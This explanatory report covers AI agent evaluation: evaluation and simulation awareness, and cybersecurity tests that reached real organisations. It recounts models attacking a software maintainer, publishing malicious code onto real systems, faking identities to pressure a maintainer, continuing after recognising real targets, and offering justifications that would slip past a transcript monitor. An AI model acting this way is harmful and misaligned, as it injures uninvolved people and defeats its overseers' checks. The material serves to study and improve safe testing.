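Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, distinguish evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that its conduct is being tested, from simulation awareness, its recognition that its surroundings aren't real. Simulation awareness can lead a test to overstate the danger, because a model may do things to targets it thinks are simulated that it wouldn't do to real people, while evaluation awareness can lead a test to understate the danger, because the model may behave better than usual.

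Researchers at AISI gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Three newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1 per cent.

We can't assume that the results for Astra and the newer Anthropic models carry over to real use. In 89 per cent of its runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. The newer Anthropic models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have better values or just be better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

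They also tested whether stronger evidence that the situation was real would stop an attack. They started from a real incident, described below, in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a software project. Long-running agents keep a summary of their earlier work, and the researchers edited this summary to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

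A more convincing scenario therefore won't necessarily improve an agent's conduct. For Mythos 5, a clear prohibition had a much larger effect than evidence that the victim was real. The experiment was a simulation, and the researchers left Astra out because it was too aware of this. Mythos 5 may also have recognised the simulation without mentioning it. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which this reduced behaviour linked to evaluation awareness and made the model act more as it would in deployment.

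### When a test reaches real people

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as part of the test. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during six runs.

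The models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a practice network. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into its target, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

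Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 300 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

UK AISI had a similar incident that month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

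Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task was impossible within its intended limits. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

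Testers therefore have to trade realism against containment. A sealed network protects outsiders, but it removes much of what makes the real world difficult and may make it easier for the agent to recognise the test. An open network measures ability better but puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. Telling agents that everything is simulated is also risky, because an agent that believes this has less reason to stop if containment fails and it reaches real systems.

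Some measures improve containment without making tests much less realistic. Testers can let an agent reach a short list of approved addresses and block the rest. They can also state truthfully which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks this might have prevented its incidents. AISI now plans finer network controls, extra checks that tasks are solvable, and monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Its staff discovered the July incident through a general alert about unusual traffic, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began.

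Office tests rarely need the open internet. An agent can use real mail software in test accounts that exchange messages only with one another, although testers still have to give those accounts a believable history.

### What only real use can reveal

Even a perfectly realistic workspace would not test how an agent handles work over a long period. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers a result from responsibilities that continue while other people respond and circumstances change. Claw-Eval and ClawEnvKit mostly test the first kind. An agent that merges one month's sales files correctly may do badly at maintaining a customer list for six months. Small errors can build up in the list and in the agent's own notes, and a new manager may want things done differently.

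Users may also become less careful over time. People who check every email in the first week may approve them unread by the third month, which makes the same agent more dangerous because its mistakes reach customers. Other mistakes can stay hidden for months. A contract summary that omits a renewal date can satisfy the user, the rubric and the judge, and the omission may go unnoticed until the contract renews automatically.

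Companies can detect some of these problems by monitoring agents in use. Li and colleagues describe automated tests as one layer of evaluation and say that monitoring, user feedback and human studies remain essential. That view seems more accurate than their claim that mock services are sufficient. Monitoring covers the requests that people actually make, including ones no test author would have thought of. A company can also use it to check whether benchmark scores predict performance in real use, by running two agents on similar work and comparing their error rates with their scores.

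The main drawback is that problems reach users before anyone can fix them. Real jobs also have no reference answer, and dissatisfied users often don't explain what went wrong. A company can limit the damage by starting with reversible work, such as writing drafts for a person to send. It can then have someone check a random sample of jobs each month. If 300 randomly chosen jobs contained no serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent, as in the safety tests discussed earlier, but this estimate would apply to the company's own work.

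Monitors should rely more on what agents do than on how they explain it. Mythos 5 repeatedly gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor, which checks transcripts after the fact, would probably not have flagged what the model did in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. A record of the emails an agent sent or the files it deleted is harder to explain away. Reading these records also means reading employees' and customers' messages, so a company has to decide in advance who may see them and for how long.

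Some work can be judged only after people have used it. To check such work, a company could choose 50 jobs at random each quarter and ask the people who used the results whether the figures proved correct and what they had to redo. The answers would come too late to help with those jobs, but the company could use them to turn the jobs into new test tasks with known outcomes.
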